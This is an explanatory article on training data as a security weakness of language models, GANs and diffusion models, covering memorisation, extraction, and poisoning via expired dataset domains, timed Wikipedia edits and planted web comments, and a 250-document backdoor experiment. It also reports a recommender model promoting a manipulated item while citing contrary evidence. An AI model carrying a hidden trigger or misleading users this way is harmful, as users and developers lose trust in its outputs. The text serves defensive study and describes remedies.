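# Training data as a security weakness of generative AI: language models, GANs and diffusion models

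## How language models, GANs and diffusion models learn from data

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or program code. Most are large language models, which write text a small piece at a time, or generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, which mostly make pictures. All three learn from examples rather than following rules written by programmers for choosing words or colouring pixels. Developers gather a very large set of examples, called the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its weights, until the output resembles the examples.

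Training a model on examples creates two security weaknesses. The first is that anyone who can add to or change the training data has some influence over the model, because the examples determine what it does. The largest models train on trillions of words or billions of pictures, mostly from the open web, which is too much for anyone to review. The second is that traces of the examples remain in the model's weights, and someone with access only to the finished model can sometimes recover them.

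### Weights, losses and steps

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. The computer takes a batch of examples, calculates the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it. That collection of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

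The process then repeats with the next batch. Practical optimisers refine this rule but keep its core. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes Beam, a language model with 501.3 billion weights. The published figures imply that the main stage of its training took about 470,000 steps, each on about 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The run used 6,144 processors for less than four weeks.

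Each training step combines the effects of all the examples in the batch, and the finished weights contain no record of which document caused which change. A developer who later learns that a source was bad therefore cannot look up its contribution and subtract it, whereas a reviewer of a conventional program may be able to find the faulty line. Training is also guided only by the loss, which does not measure whether a sentence is true or why its author posted it.

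### Language models

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Beam's vocabulary has 151,936 of them. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, set out in a survey of image models that borrows the method. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the usual training loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of that sum with its sign reversed:

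L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of a training text. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in the text.

Suppose a context occurs ten times in the training data, followed nine times by token A and once by token B. If the model gives A probability p and B probability 1 − p, its average loss over the ten occurrences is −(9 log p + log(1 − p))/10. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 at p = 0.5 and reaches its minimum, 0.325, at p = 0.9, so the model does best by matching the proportions in the data. At p = 0.99 the loss rises to 0.470, because the model gives B a probability of only 0.01 and the single occurrence of B then adds a large loss.

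The same calculation shows what a tampered document can do. If someone adds nine more passages in which B follows, B now follows in ten of 19 passages, and its best probability rises from 10% to about 53%. If the context is an odd phrase that occurs only in the attacker's documents, the loss is lowest when the model gives the attacker's continuation a probability of one, however many trillions of other tokens the data contain. This is part of why a small number of documents can be enough. A real model uses the same weights for all contexts rather than a table of counts, which lets it handle sentences that weren't in its training data but also makes these calculations only approximate.

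To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z). The discriminator takes any image x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. One formula covers both:

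min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, taken over real images x in the first term and over random numbers z in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V, which happens when real images score high and generated ones score low. It adjusts the generator's weights to lower V, which happens when generated images score high. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated the two, one step each. The discriminator's step uses a batch of real images and a batch of random numbers. The generator's step draws fresh random numbers, passes them through the generator, and passes the resulting images through the discriminator.

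Only the discriminator's step uses the training data. The part of the formula that contains real images, log D(x), does not contain G, so it contributes nothing to the generator's gradient. The generator learns only from how the discriminator's score for a generated image would change if, for example, a patch were darker or an edge sharper.

It can learn a great deal from that signal all the same. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns

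D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_data and p_gen are the frequencies with which an image like x turns up among real and generated images. Where the real ones are three times as common, the score is 0.75, and the gradient pulls the generator towards making more of them. The pull ends when the frequencies match and the score is one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the indirect route might be a statistical advantage, since "components of the input are not copied directly into the generator's parameters". That is true, but the comfort is limited. The discriminator does have the pictures, and the point where the game settles is a generator that reproduces the data. GANs leak differently from the other families, which is not the same as not leaking.

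The training sets were small by later standards. The 2014 experiments used MNIST, the Toronto Face Database and CIFAR-10, which contain small images of digits, faces and everyday objects. GANs later grew much larger, but Wu and colleagues describe their training as notoriously unstable and hard to extend beyond curated sets of one kind of image. In a common failure, the generator produces the same few convincing images repeatedly.

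### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method its standard form. Take a training image x₀ and a sheet of random noise ε of the same size, pick a step number t between 1 and 1,000, and mix the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ follows a fixed schedule from almost one down to almost zero. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the image has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise 0.96 at step 500, and by step 1,000 the image's weight is well under one hundredth. The network receives the mixture and the step number and returns a guess at the noise, written ε̂. Its loss is the squared distance between the guess and the truth:

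L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² ]

Training repeats this with a random image, a random step and fresh noise each time.

A network that can only clean up pictures becomes a generator when it starts from pure noise:

1. Fill the canvas with random noise and call it x₁₀₀₀.
2. Run the network on the canvas to get its estimate of the noise in it.
3. Subtract a small part of that estimate, rescale, and add a little fresh noise z: xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z. Here αₜ is the single-step counterpart of ᾱₜ, and σₜ sets how much fresh noise goes in.
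4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to t = 1, leaving out the fresh noise the last time.

A model that follows written prompts uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers, which the network takes as an extra input at every step. Its training data therefore includes captions as well as images.

Running a large network a thousand times to generate one picture is slow. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) showed how to sample 10 to 50 times faster without changing the training. A more recent variant, flow matching, mixes image and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction from noise to image, which further reduces the number of steps.

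Unlike a GAN's generator, a diffusion model's network gets its gradient directly from real images. When the training set is finite, the best possible guess at the noise depends only on which training images could lie underneath, and as the noise decreases, one image becomes much more likely than the rest. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore return its training images and almost nothing else. The counting example implies the same for language models. In practice, models don't copy everything because training stops early and the network has limited capacity. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, has 890 million weights and learned from 160 million images. That is between five and six weights per image, which is far too few to store every image but enough to store some of them.

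### Where each family is in use

Nasr and colleagues noted in 2023 that diffusion models had largely replaced GANs in image generation, and this has not changed since. Wu and colleagues still find GANs useful when an image must be generated in a single pass or when the user wants fine control over its features. Diffusion is also used for tasks other than image generation, such as planning how to synthesise materials (*DiffSyn*, 2025).

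Language models have spread furthest. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that can fetch data, operate other software and carry out actions as well as answer questions. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex work inside a company's code and can run commands there. The security of training data matters more for such systems, because a planted behaviour could affect a real machine as well as the text the model produces.

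The families now overlap. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) converts images into discrete codes and predicts the codes, much as a language model predicts tokens. The related *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) also uses discrete codes but recovers them by a form of diffusion. Wu and colleagues describe Transfusion, a single network trained with the cross-entropy loss on text and the diffusion loss on image patches.

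Microsoft's image generator in *Mage-Flow* (2026) combines elements of all three families. A model from the Qwen series, which handles both text and images, reads the prompts, and a flow-matching network makes the picture. The engineers added a GAN-style discriminator for a fast version that needs only four steps and makes a large image in 0.59 seconds, compared with 4.37 seconds for the ordinary version. A weakness in one family may therefore affect a product classed as another.

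### How much data, and from where

GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, learned from 40 gigabytes of text in just over 8 million documents, as cited in *What Survives a Loop?* (2026). *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) puts the training data at about 1.8 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens.

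For Beam's training set, for example, Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages, some from outside suppliers and some from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. Further filtering and the addition of program code and scientific material produced a set of 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. The model trained on these 1.73 times on average, and on the code 2.32 times, for a total of 23.8 trillion tokens. Assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading day and night would need about 78,000 years to read the distinct tokens once.

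Software sorts the training data because there is too much for people to read. To choose filters, Reflection's engineers had an AI model grade a random sample of thousands of documents in each subject from 0 to 4. Rules and classifiers that need little computing power had to handle the rest of the 97 billion documents. Such filters measure a document's quality rather than its author's intent. They catch spam and broken pages, but a fluent, well-formatted page with one planted falsehood would probably score well. Some pipelines also include a security check. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a blocklist of web addresses, which works against domains already known to be malicious.

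Stricter filtering can also discard useful data and make a model worse. Reflection found that a standard set of filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in the technical web pages it wanted to keep. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of an extra filter on nearly 1.2 billion records from a successor to LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. The filter kept 43% of the records, but the developers dropped it because the resulting model was worse overall, and its score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. Developers have good commercial reasons to include more of the web, but doing so makes it easier for anyone who can publish there to get material into the training data.

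Crawls are the largest source, but developers also use others. The images for *JoyAI-Image* (2026) came from professional photography platforms and internal collections as well as the web. Companies that run chatbots can also train on what users type, and several do so unless the user opts out. Other training material is generated by AI models or other programs. *Motif 3* (2026) lists synthetic questions and answers among its sources, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists machine-written explanations and translations of program code, and the pictures for *Lens* (2026) include words that a program printed on random backgrounds. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), however, DeepSeek filtered out text from weaker models because it added little information.

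| Model | Output | Training data | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | text | 23.8 trillion tokens, 13.7 trillion distinct | web 40%, code 35%, science and mathematics 24% |
| *Motif 3* | text | 12.5 trillion tokens | web documents, code, science, synthetic text |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | text and code | 10.6 trillion tokens | public code repositories, web pages, synthetic code |
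| *Mage-Flow* | images | 1.3 billion image-text pairs, from 10 billion | open datasets, synthetic images of rare subjects |
| *Lens* | images | 800 million images | public, private and synthetic images |
| *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* | images | 374 million image-text pairs | 326 million from the web, 48 million AI-generated |
| *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* | images | 137 million image-text pairs | LAION, COYO and other public sets |

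AI-generated captions deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Captions from the web are often poor, so *Mage-Flow* used a Qwen model to write new ones for its images, and *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* did the same for most of its images. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* also used Qwen models to annotate images and remove mismatched captions. Image generators from two American companies now depend on one family of models from Alibaba. A fault in those models, planted or accidental, could pass into all of the generators, though there is no sign of one.

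### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Most of the data goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage. A pretrained language model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the engineers made a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. They first fine-tuned each expert, which means they trained it further on chosen examples of the desired behaviour. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Finally, they trained one model to match the outputs of all the experts.

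The line between pretraining and post-training is not sharp. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) splits pretraining into 10 trillion tokens of general material, 1 trillion of more strictly selected material and 0.9 trillion that already include examples of reasoning and agent work. Reflection calls its intermediate stage midtraining. For security, the useful distinction is who can reach the data. Content from anyone's website may end up in a pretraining set, whereas fewer people usually handle post-training data. An attacker who does reach post-training data may need to change much less, though, because post-training sets can be small. The reinforcement learning stage of *Mage-Flow* used about 20,000 prompts, after pretraining on more than a billion images. Reinforcement learning can also be very large. Beam's produced over 100 million attempts, and at that stage a developer also has to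 trust the tasks and the graders.

Unlike training, retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system looks up documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Because the knowledge stays outside the weights, as Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Trustworthiness Landscape of State-of-the-art Generative Models*, an operator can update or delete it. A bad document can still do harm until it is removed. *SafeGEO* (2026) reports tests of AI recommendation agents with documents altered to favour one item. Across 22 kinds of manipulation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model of its series, promoted that item in 63% of cases, often while citing the evidence against it. Direct instructions to the model were among the least effective manipulations, at 42%, while leaving out caveats reached 68%. Removing a retrieved document also removes its effect,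 which is not true of a document the model has trained on. When a chatbot repeats a falsehood, its answer may not show whether it learned the falsehood in training or read it in a retrieved document.

### From data into the model, and back out

Poisoning means placing data in a training set to change what the model learns. The attacker does not need access to the developer's computers, only to something the developer will collect. Researchers measure the amount of poisoned data either as the poison rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned, or as the number of poisoned documents. The two measures can give very different impressions. A thousand poisoned pages among Beam's 97 billion documents would be a poison rate of only about one in a hundred million, but they might still be harmful.

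Some poisoning changes the model's behaviour generally, for example by making a false claim more likely in every conversation. A backdoor teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The model otherwise works normally. Examples with and without the trigger are different contexts, so the model can achieve a low training loss on both. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it.

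Generative models can memorize particular training examples, storing them in their weights. Extraction is getting a model to output such examples word for word, or nearly so. An exact match is too strict a test for images, so Nasr and colleagues use a distance instead. They count a training image x as extractable if an efficient procedure that is not given x can obtain from the model an image x̂ whose distance from x is below a set threshold. They distinguish attackers who can only send prompts and see the results (black-box access) from those who have the weights and can run the network however they like (white-box access). Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access.

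In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the examples it uses, so an unusually low loss on a record, compared with similar records, is evidence that the record was among them. Nasr and colleagues call this a mild breach of privacy compared with extraction, which is true for a photograph that is already on the web. But if developers trained a model only on scans of patients with one particular disease, anyone who learns that a person's scan was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

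## Expired domains and web comments: how outsiders get content into training data

An outsider who wants to poison a model can put up a web page, but can't be sure that a crawler will collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two more reliable methods. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can take over a listed address and change what people download from it. An attacker can also edit a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied into one of the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes for others to use. In 2022, anyone could work out roughly when a given article would be copied.

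### Buying an address that a dataset lists

Publishers of large image datasets mostly distribute an index that lists each image's web address and caption, rather than the images themselves. The images in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and other people own the copyright in them. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that visits the addresses and saves whatever comes back, sometimes years after the index was published.

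The index stays fixed while the web changes. Owners lease domain names by the year, and when an owner stops paying, anyone else can take over the name. The new owner then decides which picture every later downloader receives. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because people who train on the dataset get a different picture from the one its compilers saw.

To find out how many domains were for sale, researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also selling it. Seven of the datasets pair web images with captions, and the other three, which are the oldest, contain the faces of named people, mostly celebrities.

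| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.03% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 10 |
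| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.23% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 15 |

For $10,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The 2024 version of the paper uses a budget of $1,000, and its table lists 0.01% to 0.61%. The older range is still in the running text, where it is easy to mistake for the $1,000 figure.

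The first purchases give an attacker control of the most images per dollar, because some cheap domains host many of the listed images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures at roughly a seventh of a cent each. The old face datasets have the highest percentages of exposed images, but the order is reversed in absolute numbers. For example, 0.79% of FaceScrub is about 800 pictures, while 0.02% of LAION-2B-en is more than 460,000.

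New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out while the researchers were writing their paper, and on the day of its release, 0.15% of its images were on expired domains that could have been bought for $10,000. Its compilers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains they recorded early on expired in that time.

This attack only affects people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To measure how many still do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for six months, returning only "not found" errors. To separate dataset downloads from ordinary crawling, they counted an internet address only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, contacted all six domains, and made at least half of its requests to those domains for images listed in the dataset. By that strict count,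 they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

The attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, which are in the index. This matters little, since the attacker can choose which pictures to buy by their captions. The researchers tested this on CLIP, a kind of model that learns how well an image and a text match. For each of ten everyday labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions in LAION-400M that contained the word and belonged to buyable images, at a total cost below $1,000. On their own copy of the data, they replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture and trained the model from scratch. The model then gave the picture the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases. A similar test made Stable Diffusion's filter for unsafe images, which relies on CLIP, reject harmless pictures in 90% of cases. A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, far less than the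 share that was for sale.

To find out whether anyone had carried out this attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was only serving adverts, and none in LAION-400M. But about 180 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images no longer closely matched the originals, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand domains by hand. A small attack would be hard to spot among so many innocent changes.

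### Hashes, and what they cost

The standard remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any part of the file does. If the publisher puts each picture's hash in the index, the download program can hash what it receives and discard anything that does not match. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes in 2022, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, they added hashes to six more datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four from LAION. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

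Harmless changes also break a hash. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, since a website that resizes or recompresses a picture produces a new file. A developer who requires matching hashes therefore keeps only a third of the original dataset, to prevent an attack that nobody has yet caught in use. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of the pictures, but an attacker can craft an image to fool them. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Hashes also only detect changes made after the dataset was collected, so a picture that was already malicious then will still match.

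The use of hashes has been uneven since then. Three new datasets appeared without them after the first version of the paper was public. LAION (2024) re-released its largest collection after removing links to suspected child abuse material. The collection is still a list of links, although heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes a hash of each image file alongside the address. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by storing the pictures themselves, which is much easier when they are in the public domain. *Theia* (2026) still rebuilt a dataset from its list of addresses, many of them dead, and drew further addresses from the list until it had 100,000 intact images. Its downloader rejected partial files and error pages disguised as images, but a complete picture from a domain's new owner would pass that kind of check.

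### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and offers complete copies, called dumps, for download, so developers train on those instead. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment has little chance of reaching a training set. But if the edit is in place when the article is copied, it stays in that dump permanently, even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the site. Carlini and colleagues use the term frontrunning for timing an edit so that it is copied before it is reverted.

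In 2022 the English Wikipedia made its dumps on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in numerical order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the researchers could reconstruct when each article had been copied by checking which edits were in a finished dump. The pace hardly varied from one dump to the next, and their predictions of when articles would be copied in the following dump were mostly right to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits well before the predicted time risks having the edit removed before the article is copied, but waiting longer increases the risk of missing the dump.

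From the prediction errors and 18 months of records on how quickly editors revert changes, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits would have got into the dump for at least 6.5% of English articles. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier targets than the English one. The median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Training sets in smaller languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

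The 6.5% estimate is not a forecast. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would block an account or address long before it had altered that share of articles. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. However, they allowed the attacker only one try per article, and the estimate may be too low for someone targeting a few dozen obscure pages.

They proposed two changes. The first is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would then have to keep an edit in place all day, and with an average review time of 2.5 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe from a one-off edit. The second is for Wikipedia to delay each dump and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change helps much against edits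 that look correct to a human reader, or on pages that few people watch.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since changed the dumps, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 its engineers cut them from two a month to one and began publishing files from a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2* (2026), a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public work tracker. The monthly schedule gives an attacker half as many chances. The new system builds its files from a stored table of page content, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, so the timings from 2022 may not apply to it. But the old system still produces the widely used file of current articles. The engineers describe changes to schedules, file layout and checksums, but no random ordering or waiting period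 for review.

The engineers added the checksums, which are hashes of the finished files, under *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A downloader can use them to confirm that a file is the one Wikimedia published. They can't reveal an edit made before the copy, because the hash is computed from a file that already contains the edit.

The official guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats both attacks as viable threats from people with few resources. It recommends the same defences: hashes for listed images, and random order or a review period for dumps. It offers much less for general web crawls, which have no trusted first version to hash and no editor to catch a bad change. For these, it suggests trusting a captioned image only when it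 appears on many websites. It also advises organisations that cannot check their data not to use web crawls for now, but developers of large language models can hardly follow this advice.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public collection of training text. Nearly everything else comes from ordinary websites, and an attacker cannot buy all of their domains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that many sites let strangers write on their pages, so an attacker can add text without owning the domain. They took the idea from propaganda campaigns, in which one operator posts the same message through many automated accounts, but here the posts are meant for crawlers.

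A comment can fail to reach the training set at several points, which earlier work had mostly ignored. Graf and colleagues estimate the losses with a method they call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced the existing comments in their copies of those pages with short questions and answers, about 37 words each. They then ran the program that strips menus and other clutter from a page, and 71.9% of the planted comments came through. The third figure comes from the filters used to build Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language filters,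 and of those, 47.1% passed the quality filter, which leaves 5.5%. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

A chance of 0.0013 is small for any one page, but it is twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed to plant a backdoor in a separate experiment. Reaching that target would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). About 6,500 of 190,000 randomly chosen pages would have comments. Some 4,600 of the planted comments would survive extraction, and about 250 of those would pass the filters.

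The figure of 190,000 therefore overstates the work, because most of those attempts end at a page with nowhere to write. An attacker who looked for comment sections first would need to post only about 6,500 times. In other respects the estimate understates the difficulty. In a larger count of pages with comments, fewer than a quarter had a form that works without an account. If only those count, the number of random pages rises to over 800,000. The estimate also excludes spam filters and human moderators, because they don't show up in an archived page. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already visited, and the next crawl may skip some of them.

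The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a planted comment is more likely to get through if the article above it is good. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Presumably most of the loss is due to the rest of the page, which the attacker cannot rewrite.

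Some developers now have a language model rephrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it, which removes more poison than older steps in data preparation. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, it removed nearly all the artificial-looking poison. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and backdoor triggers in 6.7%, but plain claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rephrasing therefore works best against the backdoors that the 250-document figure applies to, and rather poorly against ordinary-sounding falsehoods.

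Graf and colleagues ran their test on their own copy of WordPress, the most common software behind comment sections, and not on a real website. They posted to it automatically and confirmed that the text appeared in what a crawler would collect. Evidence that unwanted material gets from the live web into training data has to come from other studies. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from tools built to trap or mislead AI crawlers, and one such page in FineWeb, a released training set. Fraudsters' pages seem to get through as well. In tests for *Scam2Prompt* (2025), four commercial models from three companies all produced addresses on the same 2,029 malicious domains. The researchers attribute the overlap to the companies crawling the same web. This explanation is likely, but they infer it from the overlap and do not trace it through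 the training data.

Adverts seem to be a poor route into training data, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Adverts load through small programs that run in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them, so 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the researchers loaded 10,000 live pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them showed the advert in a separate frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The little text that did appear came from the advertising networks' own software, not from advertisers.

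### What the comments did to trained models

To test whether poisoned text in the training data changes a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text from Dolma 3 with poison mixed in. The poison was a set of short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna. It made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. They then asked each model new questions of the same sort and compared the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%.

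After pretraining, the effect was clear in models of every size. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model went from 55.3% to 73.9% and the largest from 52.5% to 71.5%. At the lowest rate, the largest model moved by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the smallest. The larger models had more training data, so at the same poison rate their data contained many more poisoned passages.

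In post-training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, about 40%. The largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, less than 15%, and the second largest 0.9 of 20.7. Poison written as ordinary prose, without labels marking the question and the answer, worked about as well in pretraining, but fine-tuning removed its effect entirely in the largest model. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences of two or three points are hard to tell from chance.

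These results are partly reassuring. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations weakened a simple product preference, especially in the larger models, although even the largest was far smaller than a commercial model. The experiments also used much more poisoned text than 250 comments would supply. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% of its training data is about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of the length used in the survival tests. Based on the HALFLIFE figures, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments for that many to survive. The experiments therefore do not show whether a few hundred surviving comments could change a large model's preferences. They also did not test backdoors, which may respond differently to later training.

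Developers could block much of this route by removing comments when they extract a page's text, or by filtering comments separately from the article. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments with suspicion. The drawback is similar to that of strict hashes, because removing all comments also removes the corrections, questions and answers that make some pages worth training on.

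## The 250-document experiment: how much poisoned data a language model needs

The target of 250 documents in the comment-section estimates comes from an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch on data that included a small number of poisoned documents. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

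Earlier researchers had mostly thought of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that poisoning 0.1% of the training data was enough for three of their four attacks, and 0.001% was enough for the simplest. But they trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text, so a given percentage always meant the same number of poisoned documents. Their results therefore could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

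If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the number of documents needed grows with the dataset, so collecting more data also protects the model. At 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average in the 2025 experiment, 0.001% of 260 billion tokens is about 1,500 documents, while 0.001% of Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens is about 140,000. More data offers no protection if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, and every added source is another place to put them.

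### The models and the poison

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power. That is 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount, which makes eight combinations of model size and amount of clean data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training set and trained each version three times with different random seeds.

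The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began like a genuine one, then contained the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

Gibberish is a practical choice for this kind of experiment because researchers can test for it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse and would continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

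### Perplexity

To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(L)

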